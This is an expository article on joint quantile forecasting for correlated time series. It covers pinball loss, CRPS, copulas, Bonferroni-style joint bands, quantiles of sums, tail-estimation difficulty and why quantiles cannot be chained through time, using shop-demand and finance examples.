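# Joint quantile forecasting of several correlated time series

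## What a quantile forecast is and what "joint" can mean

A time series is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as daily sales, hourly electricity load or quarterly inflation. Most forecasts of a series give one number for each future date, usually a mean. A quantile forecast gives a value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. Retailers use such forecasts to set stock, banks to decide how much capital to hold against losses, and central banks to show the uncertainty in their inflation forecasts. Joint quantile forecasting covers several related series together, because their extreme outcomes often occur together. People use the phrase for at least five different things, which can give very different numbers from the same data.

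### Quantiles and the loss that finds them

Suppose a shop wants enough crates of mineral water each morning to meet demand on 95% of days. The number it needs is the quantile of daily demand at level 0.95. In general, if $F(y)$ is the probability that the outcome $Y$ is at most $y$, the quantile at level $\tau$ is

$$Q(\tau)=\inf\{y : F(y)\ge \tau\},$$

the smallest value that the outcome stays at or below with probability at least $\tau$. Where $F$ rises smoothly, $Q$ is simply its inverse.

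A single stock level for the whole year would treat hot Saturdays and wet Tuesdays alike. The shop could meet demand on 95% of days and still run out on nearly every hot Saturday. Forecasters therefore want the conditional quantile, which is the quantile of the distribution of tomorrow's demand given what the shop knows tonight (the weekday, the weather forecast, last week's sales).

Nobody ever observes a quantile, only outcomes, so a forecaster needs some way of learning one from the other. The usual tool is pinball loss, which penalises errors above and below the forecast unequally. For a forecast $q$ and an outcome $y$ it is

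$$\rho_\tau(y-q)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y\ge q,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y<q.\end{cases}$$

At level 0.95, the penalty is 0.95 for each crate short and 0.05 for each crate left over, so a shortage carries nineteen times the penalty of a surplus of the same size. An example shows why this unequal penalty leads to the quantile. Demand is equally likely to be any whole number of crates from 1 to 10, and the level is 0.75 to keep the arithmetic short.

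| Crates in stock | Average cost of shortages | Average cost of leftovers | Average pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.375 | 1.125 |
| 7 | 0.450 | 0.525 | 0.975 |
| 8 | 0.225 | 0.700 | 0.925 |
| 9 | 0.075 | 0.900 | 0.975 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

The expected loss is lowest at 8 crates, which is the 0.75 quantile because demand is at most 7 with probability 0.7 and at most 8 with probability 0.8. For any distribution, a little more stock reduces the loss by $\tau$ per unit when demand exceeds the stock and increases it by $1-\tau$ per unit when it does not. Adding stock therefore lowers the expected loss as long as $\tau(1-F(q)) > (1-\tau)F(q)$, which simplifies to $F(q)<\tau$, so the shop should stop where $F(q)=\tau$. Koenker and Bassett introduced the loss in 1978, and *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) formally states that the true quantile minimises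 expected pinball loss for a continuous outcome.

Pinball loss judges one level at a time. To judge a whole forecast distribution, one can add it up over all levels, which gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1 \rho_\tau\big(y-Q(\tau)\big)\,d\tau=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx .$$

Both forms appear in *Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Implicit Quantile Networks* (2021). The right-hand form measures the gap between the forecast distribution and a perfect forecast, which would be a single step at the actual outcome. If the forecast is one number $x$ with no spread, the score reduces to $|y-x|$, as stated in *Bayesian Quantile-Based Correction and Synthesis of Hydrologic Products* (2026). CRPS is therefore in the units of the data, and one can compare it directly with an absolute error. In the example,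 the honest forecast "1 to 10, all equally likely" has an average CRPS of 1.65 crates, against 2.5 for a forecast of exactly 5.5.

Most forecasters have quantiles only on a grid of levels, so they replace the integral with an average over the grid. *CRPS Learning* (2021) gives all the percentiles as a popular choice of grid. An average over only the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't assess the forecast's tails, which often matter most.

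### Two series and what joins them

Suppose the shop, North, has a sister shop, South, where demand is also equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10 crates. A marginal forecast gives the distribution of demand for one shop on one day, without describing the other shop's demand. A joint forecast gives probabilities for pairs of outcomes, such as North selling 9 crates while South sells 3.

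These two marginal forecasts could describe three different towns. In the first, the weather drives sales at both shops, and they always sell the same amount. In the second, the two shops' sales are independent. In the third, a fixed number of customers splits between the shops, so South sells 11 crates minus whatever North sells. Each shop has the same quantiles, expected pinball loss and expected CRPS in all three towns, but the joint distribution of the two shops' sales is different in each.

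| | Lockstep | Unrelated | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that 9 crates in each shop is enough for both | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Probability that both shops want more than 8 crates | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.9 quantile of the two shops' total | 18 | 16 | 11 |
| 0.9 quantile of South's demand when North wants more than 8 | 10 | 9 | 2 |

A copula is the piece of the joint forecast that the marginals leave out. On any day North's demand lands at some level of its own forecast distribution, perhaps 0.8, and South's lands at some level of its own. The copula $C$ is the joint distribution of those two levels. Sklar's theorem states that every joint distribution splits into marginals and a copula,

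$$P(Y_N\le a,\;Y_S\le b)=C\big(F_N(a),F_S(b)\big),$$

and that, in the other direction, any copula combined with any marginals gives a valid joint distribution. When outcomes are continuous there is only one such split. (With whole crates, the marginals fix the copula only at the levels that they actually reach, which does no harm here.)

The three towns correspond to three standard copulas: $\min(u,v)$ for lockstep, $uv$ for independence and $\max(u+v-1,0)$ for perfect opposition. The probability that both series exceed their level-$u$ quantiles is $1-2u+C(u,u)$. Setting $u=0.8$ gives the second row of the table.

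A joint forecast for ten series over thirty days is a distribution in 300 dimensions. Forecasters rarely write it as a formula and instead draw samples from it. Each sample, called a sample path, is one simulated future for all series over all forecast steps. Given marginals and a copula, a forecaster can make a path by drawing a set of quantile levels from the copula and converting each level to a value with the matching marginal quantile function. Some models generate paths directly, one step at a time.

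With enough sample paths, a forecaster can answer many hard questions by adding and counting. *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead* gives the example of managers who have monthly cost forecasts for their division and want a 50% interval for the whole year. The forecaster sums the twelve months within each path, takes the 25% and 75% quantiles of those sums, and reports 1,760 to 2,145. Summing the twelve monthly 25% quantiles would not have given 1,760, because quantiles, unlike means, do not add.

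### Five things people call a joint quantile forecast

In its weakest sense, the phrase means a list with one quantile or one interval for each series. A model can take every series as input and still output only such a list. The list is enough when each series has its own decision and its own penalty, as when the managers of North and South order from separate budgets. The same is true of time steps. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a manufacturer who monitors a furnace and wants an alarm whenever the temperature in a given minute leaves the range for that minute.

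Others mean a box that contains all the series at once with a stated probability. In *Joint Prediction Bands for Macroeconomic Risk Management*, a study from Norway's central bank, Akram, Binning and Maih (2016) distinguish an interval, which covers one variable in one period, from a band, which covers one variable over a whole horizon, and a multivariate box, which covers several variables over the horizon. A single value outside the box counts as a miss for the whole box. This is the right standard for a decision maker who regards any one miss as a failure. Their example is the US Federal Reserve, which has to pursue stable prices and maximum employment together.

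Very often, users need a forecast of some function of the series, such as their sum. If one warehouse supplies both shops, its manager needs to plan for total demand rather than either shop's demand. The amount to stock is the quantile of the sum, which is 18, 16 or 11 crates in the table, depending on the town. It could be even higher than 18, for reasons related to the difficulty of tails. Value-at-risk (VaR), the finance term for a tail quantile of a loss, is also a quantile of a sum when the loss is added up over a portfolio or a week of trading.

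The function can also be a maximum. If one van serves whichever shop is busier, its size should be based on a quantile of the larger demand. This is equivalent to using a box with the same upper limit for both shops, since the larger demand is below a limit exactly when both demands are.

Finance also uses the quantile of one series given distress in another, called CoVaR. An example is the VaR of the whole banking system given that one particular bank has reached its own VaR. Definitions vary on whether the bank is exactly at that level or anywhere beyond it, and the choice changes the result. CoVaR is different from CVaR, which is the average loss of a single portfolio beyond its VaR. A supervisor who wants to charge banks for the danger they pose to others needs CoVaR, and cannot calculate it from the bank's own VaR or the system's.

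The last row of the two-shop table is a small example of the same calculation. Sample paths make it easy in principle, because the forecaster can keep only the paths in which the first series is in distress and read the quantile of the second from those. But few paths remain. Of 10,000 paths, about 500 have the first series beyond its 0.95 quantile, and only about 25 of those have the second series beyond its conditional 0.95 quantile.

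Finally, some authors use "joint" to mean a region, which is a set of combinations of values, of any shape, that contains the outcome with a stated probability. In *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*, Wolf and Wunderli (2015) compare a circle with a square for two independent standard normal errors at 95%. The circle has a radius of 2.45 and an area of 18.8, while the square has a half-width of 2.24 and an area of 20.0. The circle is smaller, but anyone who then wants separate limits for each error must draw a square around it, and that square is larger than the original one.

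When the errors are positively correlated, the circle becomes a tilted ellipse, which leaves out the corners where one series is high and the other low. A region is useful when a decision depends on the combination of values. For example, a sea wall may survive high waves or a high tide alone but not both together, so a coastal engineer needs to know which pairs of wave height and water level to design for. Points in a plane have no natural order from low to high, so statisticians have proposed several competing definitions of such a region.

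### How wide a box has to be

It is easy to mistake a box made of 90% intervals, one per series, for a region that contains all the outcomes together 90% of the time. Suppose ten independent series each have a correct 90% interval. All ten outcomes fall inside their intervals with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, so on roughly two days in three at least one series is outside its interval, even though every interval is correct.

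Dependence can change that figure a lot. If $H$ intervals each cover with probability $1-\alpha$, the probability that they all cover is between $\max(0,\,1-H\alpha)$ and $1-\alpha$. Wolf and Wunderli give these bounds for successive months of one series, but they hold for any set of outcomes. For ten 90% intervals, the range is 0 to 90%. Joint coverage is 90% when all the misses fall on the same days, and 0 when exactly one series is outside its interval every day.

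The Bonferroni correction uses the lower limit on joint coverage to build a box that contains all the outcomes with at least the desired probability. The probability of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate miss probabilities, so a forecaster who wants at most a 10% chance of any miss across the ten series can allow each one 1% and use 99% intervals. This requires no assumption about dependence. If the series are independent, the ten 99% intervals jointly cover 90.4% of the time, so they are only slightly wider than necessary. The exact level in that case, given by the Šidák adjustment, is 98.95% for each series.

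Papers differ in how harshly they judge the excess width it produces when series move together. Wolf and Wunderli call the underlying inequality crude and the resulting regions unnecessarily wide. *Model-free Bootstrap Prediction Regions for Multivariate Time Series* (2021) similarly criticizes coverage far above the stated level, particularly when the intervals are correlated. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, find the difference from an exact band negligible under mild correlation and larger under strong correlation. Their bands surround estimates of forecast accuracy, not future outcomes, but the calculation is the same because both cases involve the largest of several correlated normal variables. For ten series with jointly normal errors and the same correlation between every pair, the probability that all ten outcomes are covered is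 as follows.

| Correlation | Ten 90% intervals | Ten 99% intervals (Bonferroni) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 77% | 97% |
| 1 | 90% | 99% |

Even at a substantial correlation of 0.5, Bonferroni gives 93% joint coverage when the forecaster asked for 90%, a difference few people would work hard to remove. But at 0.9, individual intervals of about 96% would be enough, with a half-width of 2.08 standard deviations instead of Bonferroni's 2.58. For jointly normal errors, the 35% joint coverage under independence is also a lower bound, even if some correlations are negative. Šidák proved in 1967 that centred intervals on such variables cover together at least as often as they would under independence. This lower bound is not guaranteed when the errors are not jointly normal.

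Bonferroni has another drawback that the table doesn't show. It avoids modeling the dependence between series, but it requires estimates of more extreme quantiles. A 99% interval runs from the 0.005 to the 0.995 quantile, and with a hundred series the levels become 0.0005 and 0.9995. Under a normal distribution, the half-width only grows from 2.58 to 3.29 standard deviations. With heavier tails it grows faster, and the forecaster has very few past observations that extreme to learn from. Many current models never estimate such levels. Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that a model trained on levels 0.1 to 0.9 gives no reliable 0.01 or 0.99 quantile unless it is retrained.

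Sample paths offer a way around the first problem if the model that produced them has the dependence right. For each path, the forecaster finds the largest deviation from the centre of the forecast, measuring every outcome in units of its own spread. The forecaster then takes the 0.9 quantile of those largest deviations and extends every interval that many units from its centre in each direction. This accounts for dependence automatically, because a path with several large deviations contributes only its largest.

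Akram and colleagues apply a closely related method to 200,000 simulated futures for US output growth, inflation and interest rates over twenty quarters. They rank the futures by largest deviation and trace the outline of the most central ones. The resulting fan charts are substantially wider than the ordinary kind, which central banks build separately for each period and variable. *The Simulacrum* (2026) instead trains a neural network with a loss function that makes it output simultaneous bands directly.

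A box that has to hold sixty outcomes at once may be too wide to be useful. Wolf and Wunderli suggest relaxing this requirement. For a forecast of monthly inflation over two years, one might accept up to two months outside the band and control only the probability of three or more. This makes the band narrower, and the user chooses how many misses to tolerate.

### What a forecast's form allows

Perez-Diaz and colleagues come at the same confusion from the side of the forecast and not the decision. Their subject is the time series foundation model, a neural network trained on many series that forecasts new ones without being refitted. They sort the output of such models into four types:

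- point forecasts, with one value for each step;
- quantile forecasts, with values at a fixed set of levels for each step;
- parametric forecasts, with the parameters of a distribution, such as a mean and a variance, for each step;
- trajectory ensembles, which are collections of sample paths.

Quantile and parametric forecasts are both marginal. Only the trajectory ensemble is joint. The paper deals with several time steps of one series, but nothing in the argument changes if the two outcomes are North and South on one day and not Monday and Tuesday in one shop. (Readers who copy formulas from it should note that its pinball loss has the error the wrong way round, so that every loss comes out negative.)

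Their central result is that marginals do not determine the probability of an event that involves several outcomes. The proof uses Sklar's theorem. Any two continuous marginals can be combined with either the lockstep copula or the perfect-opposition copula, and each combination is a valid joint distribution with exactly those marginals. The probability that both outcomes exceed their quantiles at some level $u$ of one half or more is $1-u$ under lockstep and zero under opposition. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every quantile of every series and still disagree about the probability of a joint exceedance, and more accurate marginals would not resolve the disagreement. With more than two outcomes, the same argument works if one makes the others independent of the first pair.

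The marginals are enough to answer some questions about several outcomes. For example, the expected total is the sum of the expected values, however the outcomes depend on each other, although Perez-Diaz and colleagues list independence over time as a condition when they compute it from parametric forecasts. Marginals also put bounds on joint probabilities, as the Bonferroni argument shows, but in many cases the bounds are too wide to act on.

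Sample paths can be converted to any simpler type of forecast without further assumptions. Sorting the simulated values for one series at one step gives the quantiles, and averaging them gives the mean. Neither result retains the dependence, which can't be recovered unless the paths have been kept. Perez-Diaz and colleagues also count the conversion from paths to a parametric forecast as needing no further assumptions. That is true for dependence, but fitting a normal curve to heavy-tailed paths makes an assumption about the tails, a risk they point out. A parametric forecast yields quantiles and means directly. A quantile forecast yields the median if level 0.5 is on its grid, but it yields the mean only approximately, because the grid stops short of the tails.

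Every conversion in the other direction needs information or assumptions from outside the forecast. To turn a few quantiles into a full distribution, the forecaster must choose a family of distributions or a rule for filling the gaps. Two quantiles are enough to fix a normal distribution, but a Student-t distribution, which has heavier tails, needs at least three, some of them far into the tails. To go from marginals to paths, the forecaster must supply a copula, estimated from past data or borrowed from another model. To get probabilities from point forecasts, the forecaster needs a record of past errors.

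Perez-Diaz and colleagues classify 53 models: 28 give only point forecasts, 7 give parametric forecasts, 7 give quantiles and 11 give sample paths. Probably more than 11 can produce sample paths, because a model that forecasts each step from the previous one can build a path by feeding its own draws back in. The classification lists DeepAR, a demand-forecasting network from Amazon, as parametric, but *When Quantiles Do Not Suffice, Use Sample Paths Instead* quotes a passage from the DeepAR paper that evaluates the model by summing its sample paths over a span of time.

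Paths also take more computation and storage than quantiles, and estimating extreme quantiles requires many paths. Amazon's Chronos model produced paths, while its successors Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 produce quantiles and are more accurate and much faster, according to their developers. This is an improvement for the managers of North and South, who have separate budgets, but the manager of the shared warehouse now needs a copula to combine the two stores' forecasts.

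## Why tail quantiles are harder to forecast jointly than means

To forecast the means of ten series, a forecaster can fit one regression per series, add the ten forecasts to get the mean of the total, and feed the forecasts back into the model to extend them to next month. None of these steps requires knowing how the series' errors move together. Adding tail quantile forecasts or feeding them back into the model usually gives a wrong answer, and every estimate needs many more observations. These difficulties have separate causes, and some are much easier to work around than others.

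### Quantiles do not add

The mean of a total is the sum of the means, however the series depend on each other. For example, if two series each have standard normal outcomes, their total has mean zero. If they are also jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the total has variance $2+2\rho$ and a 95% quantile of $1.645\sqrt{2+2\rho}$.

| Correlation | 95% quantile, total of two series | 95% quantile, total of ten series |
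|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 5.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.85 | 12.20 |
| 1 | 3.29 | 16.45 |

The quantile of the total equals the sum of the separate quantiles only in the last row. That sum is the worst case for jointly normal series, but in general the quantile of the total can be higher. When the two shops North and South always sell the same amount, the 0.9 quantile of their total is 18 crates. Now suppose that South sells 10 crates whenever North sells 9, and 9 whenever North sells 10, while on all other days they still sell the same amount. Each shop's own distribution is unchanged, but the total is 19 on 20% of days. A stock of 18 is enough on only 80% of days, so the 0.9 quantile rises to 19.

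How far can this go? Andrey Kolmogorov posed the general problem of bounding the distribution of a sum when only the two marginals are known. G. D. Makarov solved it in 1981, and the usual references, as in *Sums of two dependent uniform random variables* (2026), pair his paper with Ludger Rüschendorf's *Random variables with maximum sums*. The derivation is short. Pick any number $x$. If $X\le x$ and $Y\le z-x$, the total is at most $z$, so

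$$P(X+Y\le z)\;\ge\; P(X\le x,\;Y\le z-x)\;\ge\; F_X(x)+F_Y(z-x)-1 .$$

The last step repeats the Bonferroni argument. The inequality holds for every $x$, so we can choose the $x$ that maximizes the right-hand side. For two standard normals and a positive $z$, that is $x=z/2$, which gives $2\Phi(z/2)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This reaches 0.95 at $z=3.92$, so the 95% quantile of the total cannot exceed 3.92.

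For the lower end, the sum can be at most $z$ only if $X\le x$ or $Y\le z-x$, since otherwise it would exceed $z$. The probability of this is therefore at most $F_X(x)+F_Y(z-x)$. For negative $z$, this bound is smallest at $x=z/2$, where it equals $2\Phi(z/2)$. It is less than 0.95 when $z$ is below $-0.13$, so the 95% quantile cannot be lower than that. *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum* (Schneider, 2011) gives both closed forms for normal variables with equal variances and a longer formula for unequal variances.

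The upper limit, 3.92, is well above twice 1.645 because the two series can have their worst 5% of days together without moving in lockstep. Suppose they are paired in reverse within that group, so that the worst day of one falls on the mildest bad day of the other. The average total on those days is 4.13, the same as in lockstep. In lockstep, the total ranges from 3.29 on the mildest day to very large values on the worst, whereas reverse pairing evens it out so that it is at least 3.92 on every one of those days. (Strictly, the group must be slightly over 5% of days for the quantile to approach 3.92.) At the lower limit, the series offset each other on 95% of days and both have bad days on the remaining 5%, which puts the 95% quantile of the total below its mean.

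A quantile of a total can exceed the sum of the individual quantiles even when the series are independent. Suppose that two bonds default independently, each with probability 4%, and that a default costs 100. The 95% quantile of each bond's loss, its 95% VaR, is zero. The chance of at least one default is 7.84%, so the 95% VaR of the two together is 100.

A related difficulty arises when the forecaster wants the whole vector instead of the total. The list of means is the mean of the vector, but the list of 95% quantiles is not its 95% quantile in any similar sense, since two independent series both stay below their own 95% quantiles only about 90% of the time. As Cousin and Di Bernardino (2011) explain in *On Multivariate Extensions of Value-at-Risk*, one standard replacement is the boundary of the set where the joint distribution function is at least 0.95, which contains infinitely many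 points. For two independent standard normals, it includes the pair (1.95, 1.95) and also pairs with one value near 1.645 and the other extremely high.

### A tail quantile needs more data

The variance of a sample mean is $\sigma^2/n$ for $n$ independent observations with variance $\sigma^2$. For a sample quantile at level $\tau$ it is approximately

$$\frac{\tau(1-\tau)}{n\,f(q)^2},$$

where $f(q)$ is the density of the data at the true quantile $q$. To see why, count the observations below $q$. There should be about $n\tau$, give or take $\sqrt{n\tau(1-\tau)}$. Near $q$ the sample has about $nf(q)$ observations per unit of distance, so dividing by that number turns an error in the count into an error in the value. Out in the tail the density is small, and the same miscount moves the estimate a long way.

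Estimating the quantile as precisely as the mean requires multiplying the number of observations by the ratio of the quantile estimator's variance to the mean estimator's variance.

| Level | Normal data | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 0.99 | 14 | 94 |
| 0.999 | 88 | about 4,000 |

If a year of daily data is enough to estimate the mean, estimating the 99% quantile equally precisely takes 14 years of data when the data are normal and 94 years when they follow the Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The tails of financial returns are often closer to the Student t. The median of heavy-tailed data takes fewer observations to estimate than the mean, so the difficulty comes from the tail rather than from quantiles in general.

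For a heavy-tailed series with a standard deviation of one, the 99% quantile is 2.62, and its estimate from 1,000 days of data has a standard error of 0.31. That standard error is itself doubtful, because its formula relies on a normal approximation that works poorly in the tail. In 3,000 simulations of a regression at the 2.5% level, *Extremal quantile regression* finds that the distribution of the estimates is skewed and has thick tails, and the normal approximation reproduces neither feature. *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) finds that when the data have heavy tails, including tails as heavy as those of the Student t in the table, the usual 90% confidence intervals for extreme quantiles contain the true value much less than 90% of the time. Intervals based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest and smallest observations,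 come close to 90%.

As a rule of thumb, the overview *Extremal Quantile Regression* (2016) advises using extreme value methods such as these intervals when the tail probability times the sample size, divided by the number of regressors, is below about 30. For the 1% tail in 1,000 days, the result is 10 even with a single regressor. An uneven regressor reduces the relevant count further. If a holiday indicator equals one on 2% of days, the mean effect of a holiday is estimated from 20 observations, which is few but usable. For its effect on the 99% quantile, the relevant count is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.2.

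### Joint extremes are rarer still

The marginal quantile at level 0.99 has about ten exceedances to go on in 1,000 days. A joint forecast also has to get the days right on which several series exceed their quantiles together, and their number depends on the dependence that the forecaster is trying to learn. These are the expected counts in 1,000 days when every series has a correct 99% quantile:

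| Series that must all exceed | Independent | Jointly normal, correlation 0.5 | Lockstep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.37 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.0000001 | 0.07 | 10 |

If the days are independent of one another, an expected count of 1.3 means a 27% chance of seeing no joint exceedance in four years of trading. For two independent series, that chance is 90%. A forecaster who finds none has therefore learned little about which case applies. Collecting 30 joint exceedances from the normal pair would take about 23,000 trading days, or 92 years.

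The dependence that matters for averages is easier to estimate. All 1,000 days, including the quiet ones, contribute to an estimate of the correlation between two series, and at a true correlation of 0.5 the standard error is about 0.02 for normal data. Adding more series doesn't change this much, because each of the 45 correlations among ten series is still estimated from all the days. But ten series also form 1,013 groups of two or more that could exceed their quantiles together, and most of those groups will never have done so in the sample.

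Forecasters usually respond by estimating dependence from less extreme days. At level 0.95 the normal pair has about 12 joint exceedances in 1,000 days, nine times as many as at 0.99. They must then extrapolate to 0.99, and the result depends on tail dependence, the limiting probability that one series is extreme given that the other is. The shortage of joint events also weakens any later test of the forecast.

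### Fitting several equations at once

A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts each series from the recent past of all of them. With ten series and one lag, every equation has the same 11 regressors, a constant and ten lagged values. The errors of the ten equations are usually correlated, but in 1962 the econometrician Arnold Zellner showed that when all the equations have the same regressors, fitting them one at a time gives the same coefficient estimates as fitting them jointly.

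Pollock, in *Seemingly-Unrelated Regressions*, gives the algebra. Let $X$ be the matrix of regressors, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the errors across equations, and $y$ all the outcomes stacked into one long column, series by series. The efficient joint estimator is generalised least squares, which weights the observations by the inverse of the error covariance. Written with the Kronecker product $\otimes$, which builds a large matrix out of scaled copies of a smaller one, it is

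$$\hat{\beta}=\big(\Sigma^{-1}\otimes X'X\big)^{-1}\big(\Sigma^{-1}\otimes X'\big)\,y=\big(I\otimes (X'X)^{-1}X'\big)\,y .$$

$\Sigma$ cancels, leaving ordinary least squares applied to each series separately. The forecaster in the example can estimate 110 coefficients in ten separate regressions without knowing any of the 55 variances and covariances in $\Sigma$. The errors of the other equations would help only if they contained information about the regressors' effects, but least squares has already made them uncorrelated with every regressor. The result requires all equations to have exactly the same regressors. If one equation omits a variable, $\Sigma$ no longer cancels, and joint estimation is more precise.

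Quantile regressions can also be estimated one equation at a time, because the pinball loss of each series contains only that series' coefficients. Separate estimation loses no precision if the regressors affect neither the density of each error at its quantile nor the probability that two series exceed their quantiles together, because the weights used in joint estimation then cancel much as they do for least squares. This is roughly the case in which the regressors shift the distributions without widening them, so a forecaster has little need for a separate regression at each quantile level. When volatility changes with the regressors, the errors of the other series contain information that can make the estimates more precise. Jun and Pinkse (2009), in *Efficient Semiparametric Seemingly Unrelated Quantile Regression Estimation*, propose an efficient estimator for such systems.

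This difference between means and quantiles is smaller than it first seems, because Zellner's result holds only under special conditions. It fails for least squares when the error covariances vary with the regressors. *Semiparametric Gaussian copula models* (2013) finds that, for errors joined by a normal copula, separate and joint estimation of regression coefficients are equally efficient when the marginals are normal, but in general not otherwise. The paper leaves open how large the gain from joint estimation would be.

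The number of coefficients is a more serious obstacle. The rule of thumb for tail regressions is to have at least 30 tail observations per coefficient. With 1,000 days of data and 11 regressors, a regression for the 1% quantile has 1,000 × 0.01 / 11, or about 0.9. A regression for the mean has about 91 observations per coefficient. The tail regression would need 33,000 days to reach 30.

### Quantiles cannot be chained through time

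A VAR for means predicts one step ahead, but a forecaster can use it for any horizon by inserting the first forecast as if it were data and predicting again. The law of iterated expectations justifies this. Today's expectation of tomorrow's forecast equals today's forecast:

$$E\big[E[Y\mid \text{tomorrow's information}]\;\big|\;\text{today's information}\big]=E[Y\mid \text{today's information}].$$

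Quantiles have no such law. Suppose that on Monday night North's manager wants the 0.9 quantile of Wednesday's demand. The probability of a heat warning is 0.2, and she will know by Tuesday night whether there is one. If there is no warning, demand will be 10 crates. If there is, demand will be 20 crates with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise.

Suppose a forecaster predicts demand on Monday and updates the forecast on Tuesday, when a warning arrives with probability 0.2. Without a warning, demand will be 10 crates. With one, it will be 20 crates with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise. Tuesday's mean forecast will therefore be 10 or 12 crates. Weighted by probability, these average 10.4, which is also Monday's mean forecast. Quantiles don't combine this way. Tuesday's 0.9 quantile will be 10 without a warning and 20 with one. The average of these two values is 12, and their 0.9 quantile is 20,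 but the correct 0.9 quantile on Monday is 10, because demand will be 10 crates with probability 0.96.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the warning has probability 0.08 and always brings demand of 20, and demand also reaches 20 with probability 0.08 when there is no warning. Tuesday's quantile will then be 10 with probability 0.92, so chaining gives 10. But the correct quantile is 20, because the total probability that demand reaches 20 is about 0.15.

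Monday's quantile always lies between the lowest and highest of Tuesday's possible quantiles, though it need not equal their average. For example, if a stock of 20 will be enough at the 0.9 level whatever happens on Tuesday, it is also enough at that level on Monday. *A survey of time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2016) accordingly classifies VaR as weakly but not strongly time consistent. In the far tail, the average can differ widely from the quantile given less information. In a worked example from *Modeling and evaluating conditional quantile dynamics in VaR forecasts* (2023), the 0.5% quantile given full information averages -1.86, while the 0.5% quantile given less information is -2.69.

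The reason is that Monday's quantile corresponds to different levels on Tuesday. In the first example, 10 crates are enough with probability 1 if there is no warning and 0.8 if there is, and only the average of these probabilities matters on Monday. A forecaster who has kept only the 0.9 quantiles can't compute that average. *Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) reaches the same conclusion for sequences of decisions, where the quantile at one date generally depends on the quantiles at all levels at the next.

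If a price moves each day by an independent standard normal amount, chaining the 95% quantile adds 1.645 per day. After two days this gives 3.29, which is the 99% quantile; the correct 95% quantile is 2.33. After ten days it gives 16.4 instead of 5.2. The method assumes that every day's move is at its 95% quantile, which is equivalent to the lockstep addition in the earlier table.

Klüppelberg and Zhang (2015), in *Time-consistency of risk measures with GARCH volatilities and their estimation*, prove that chaining also fails in a GARCH model, where a large move today raises tomorrow's volatility. They still define a "time-consistent" VaR by chaining and derive a formula for it. Suppose shocks are normal, the current variance is 1, and the next variance is 0.05 plus 0.10 times the squared loss plus 0.85 times the current variance. Their formula then gives 1.86 for the 95% VaR of the loss two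 days ahead, while the ordinary VaR is about 1.64. Their version is convenient because the VaR of several days' losses is the sum of the daily VaRs, but the probability that a bank's loss exceeds it is no longer 5%.

Simulation can forecast the ordinary quantile several steps ahead. *Using quantile time series and historical simulation to forecast financial risk* (2025) starts from a one-step VaR model and divides each past return by the VaR forecast for that day. It then draws one of these ratios at random, multiplies it by the next day's VaR to get a simulated return, updates the VaR, and repeats until the end of the horizon. The forecast is the quantile of the summed returns over many such paths. The method treats the ratios as independent draws from one distribution, so the whole distribution of returns has to scale in proportion to VaR, which is a stronger requirement than a correct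 VaR on each day.

*Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (2026) estimates a VAR at each quantile level and then iterates that level's coefficients forward with normally distributed shocks, on the grounds that shocks added up over many periods become approximately normal. The argument is reasonable for the middle of the distribution at long horizons. It is weaker for the tails, where the sums take longest to become approximately normal, and it doesn't justify using coefficients fitted at one level for every step of the forecast.

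One way to forecast quantiles several steps ahead is to fit a separate regression for each horizon. Gao, Liu and Peng (2026) do this in *Time-Varying Quantile VAR Models*. They show that even with one series and one lag, forecasting several steps ahead involves multiplying the coefficients from each step, and the quantile of a product is not the product of the quantiles. Their data are monthly US industrial production from 1919 to 2025 and the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds, a measure of credit stress. In their version with constant coefficients, a one-standard-deviation rise in the gap is associated with a 0.9 quantile of growth that is 10.2 percentage points higher one month ahead. For average growth over the next three months, the direct estimate at the same quantile is 7.0 points lower, but its 95% confidence interval runs from -34.6 to 20.6, so 107 years of data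 are not enough to determine its sign. The corresponding interval at the median is much narrower, from -14.1 to -7.7.

### Where the contrast is overstated

The managers of North and South can ignore most of this because they have separate budgets and need only a list of quantiles. They still have few tail observations, but that would be true even with one shop.

Means can be forecast without modelling the dependence between series only for sums and other linear functions. If one van serves whichever of two shops is busier, its average load is 5.5 crates when the shops sell the same amount, 7.15 when their sales are independent, and 8 when a fixed number of customers splits between them. Forecasting this average therefore requires a model of how the shops' sales depend on each other.

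The problems with addition and time arise only when a forecaster reduces the forecast to a few quantiles too early. A joint model that correctly describes the whole distribution yields every quantile of every series, total and horizon. For jointly normal series, the means and covariances are enough to calculate any quantile of any total. For other distributions, the forecaster can estimate quantiles from sample paths.

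A parametric model also needs less data. If the observations are known to be normal, the 99% quantile can be estimated as the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations. This takes 3.7 times as many observations as estimating the mean alone, rather than 14 times, because every day's observation helps to locate the tail. Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out more generally that, in large samples, a model from the right family estimates its parameters as precisely as possible, while a model from the wrong family loses this advantage.

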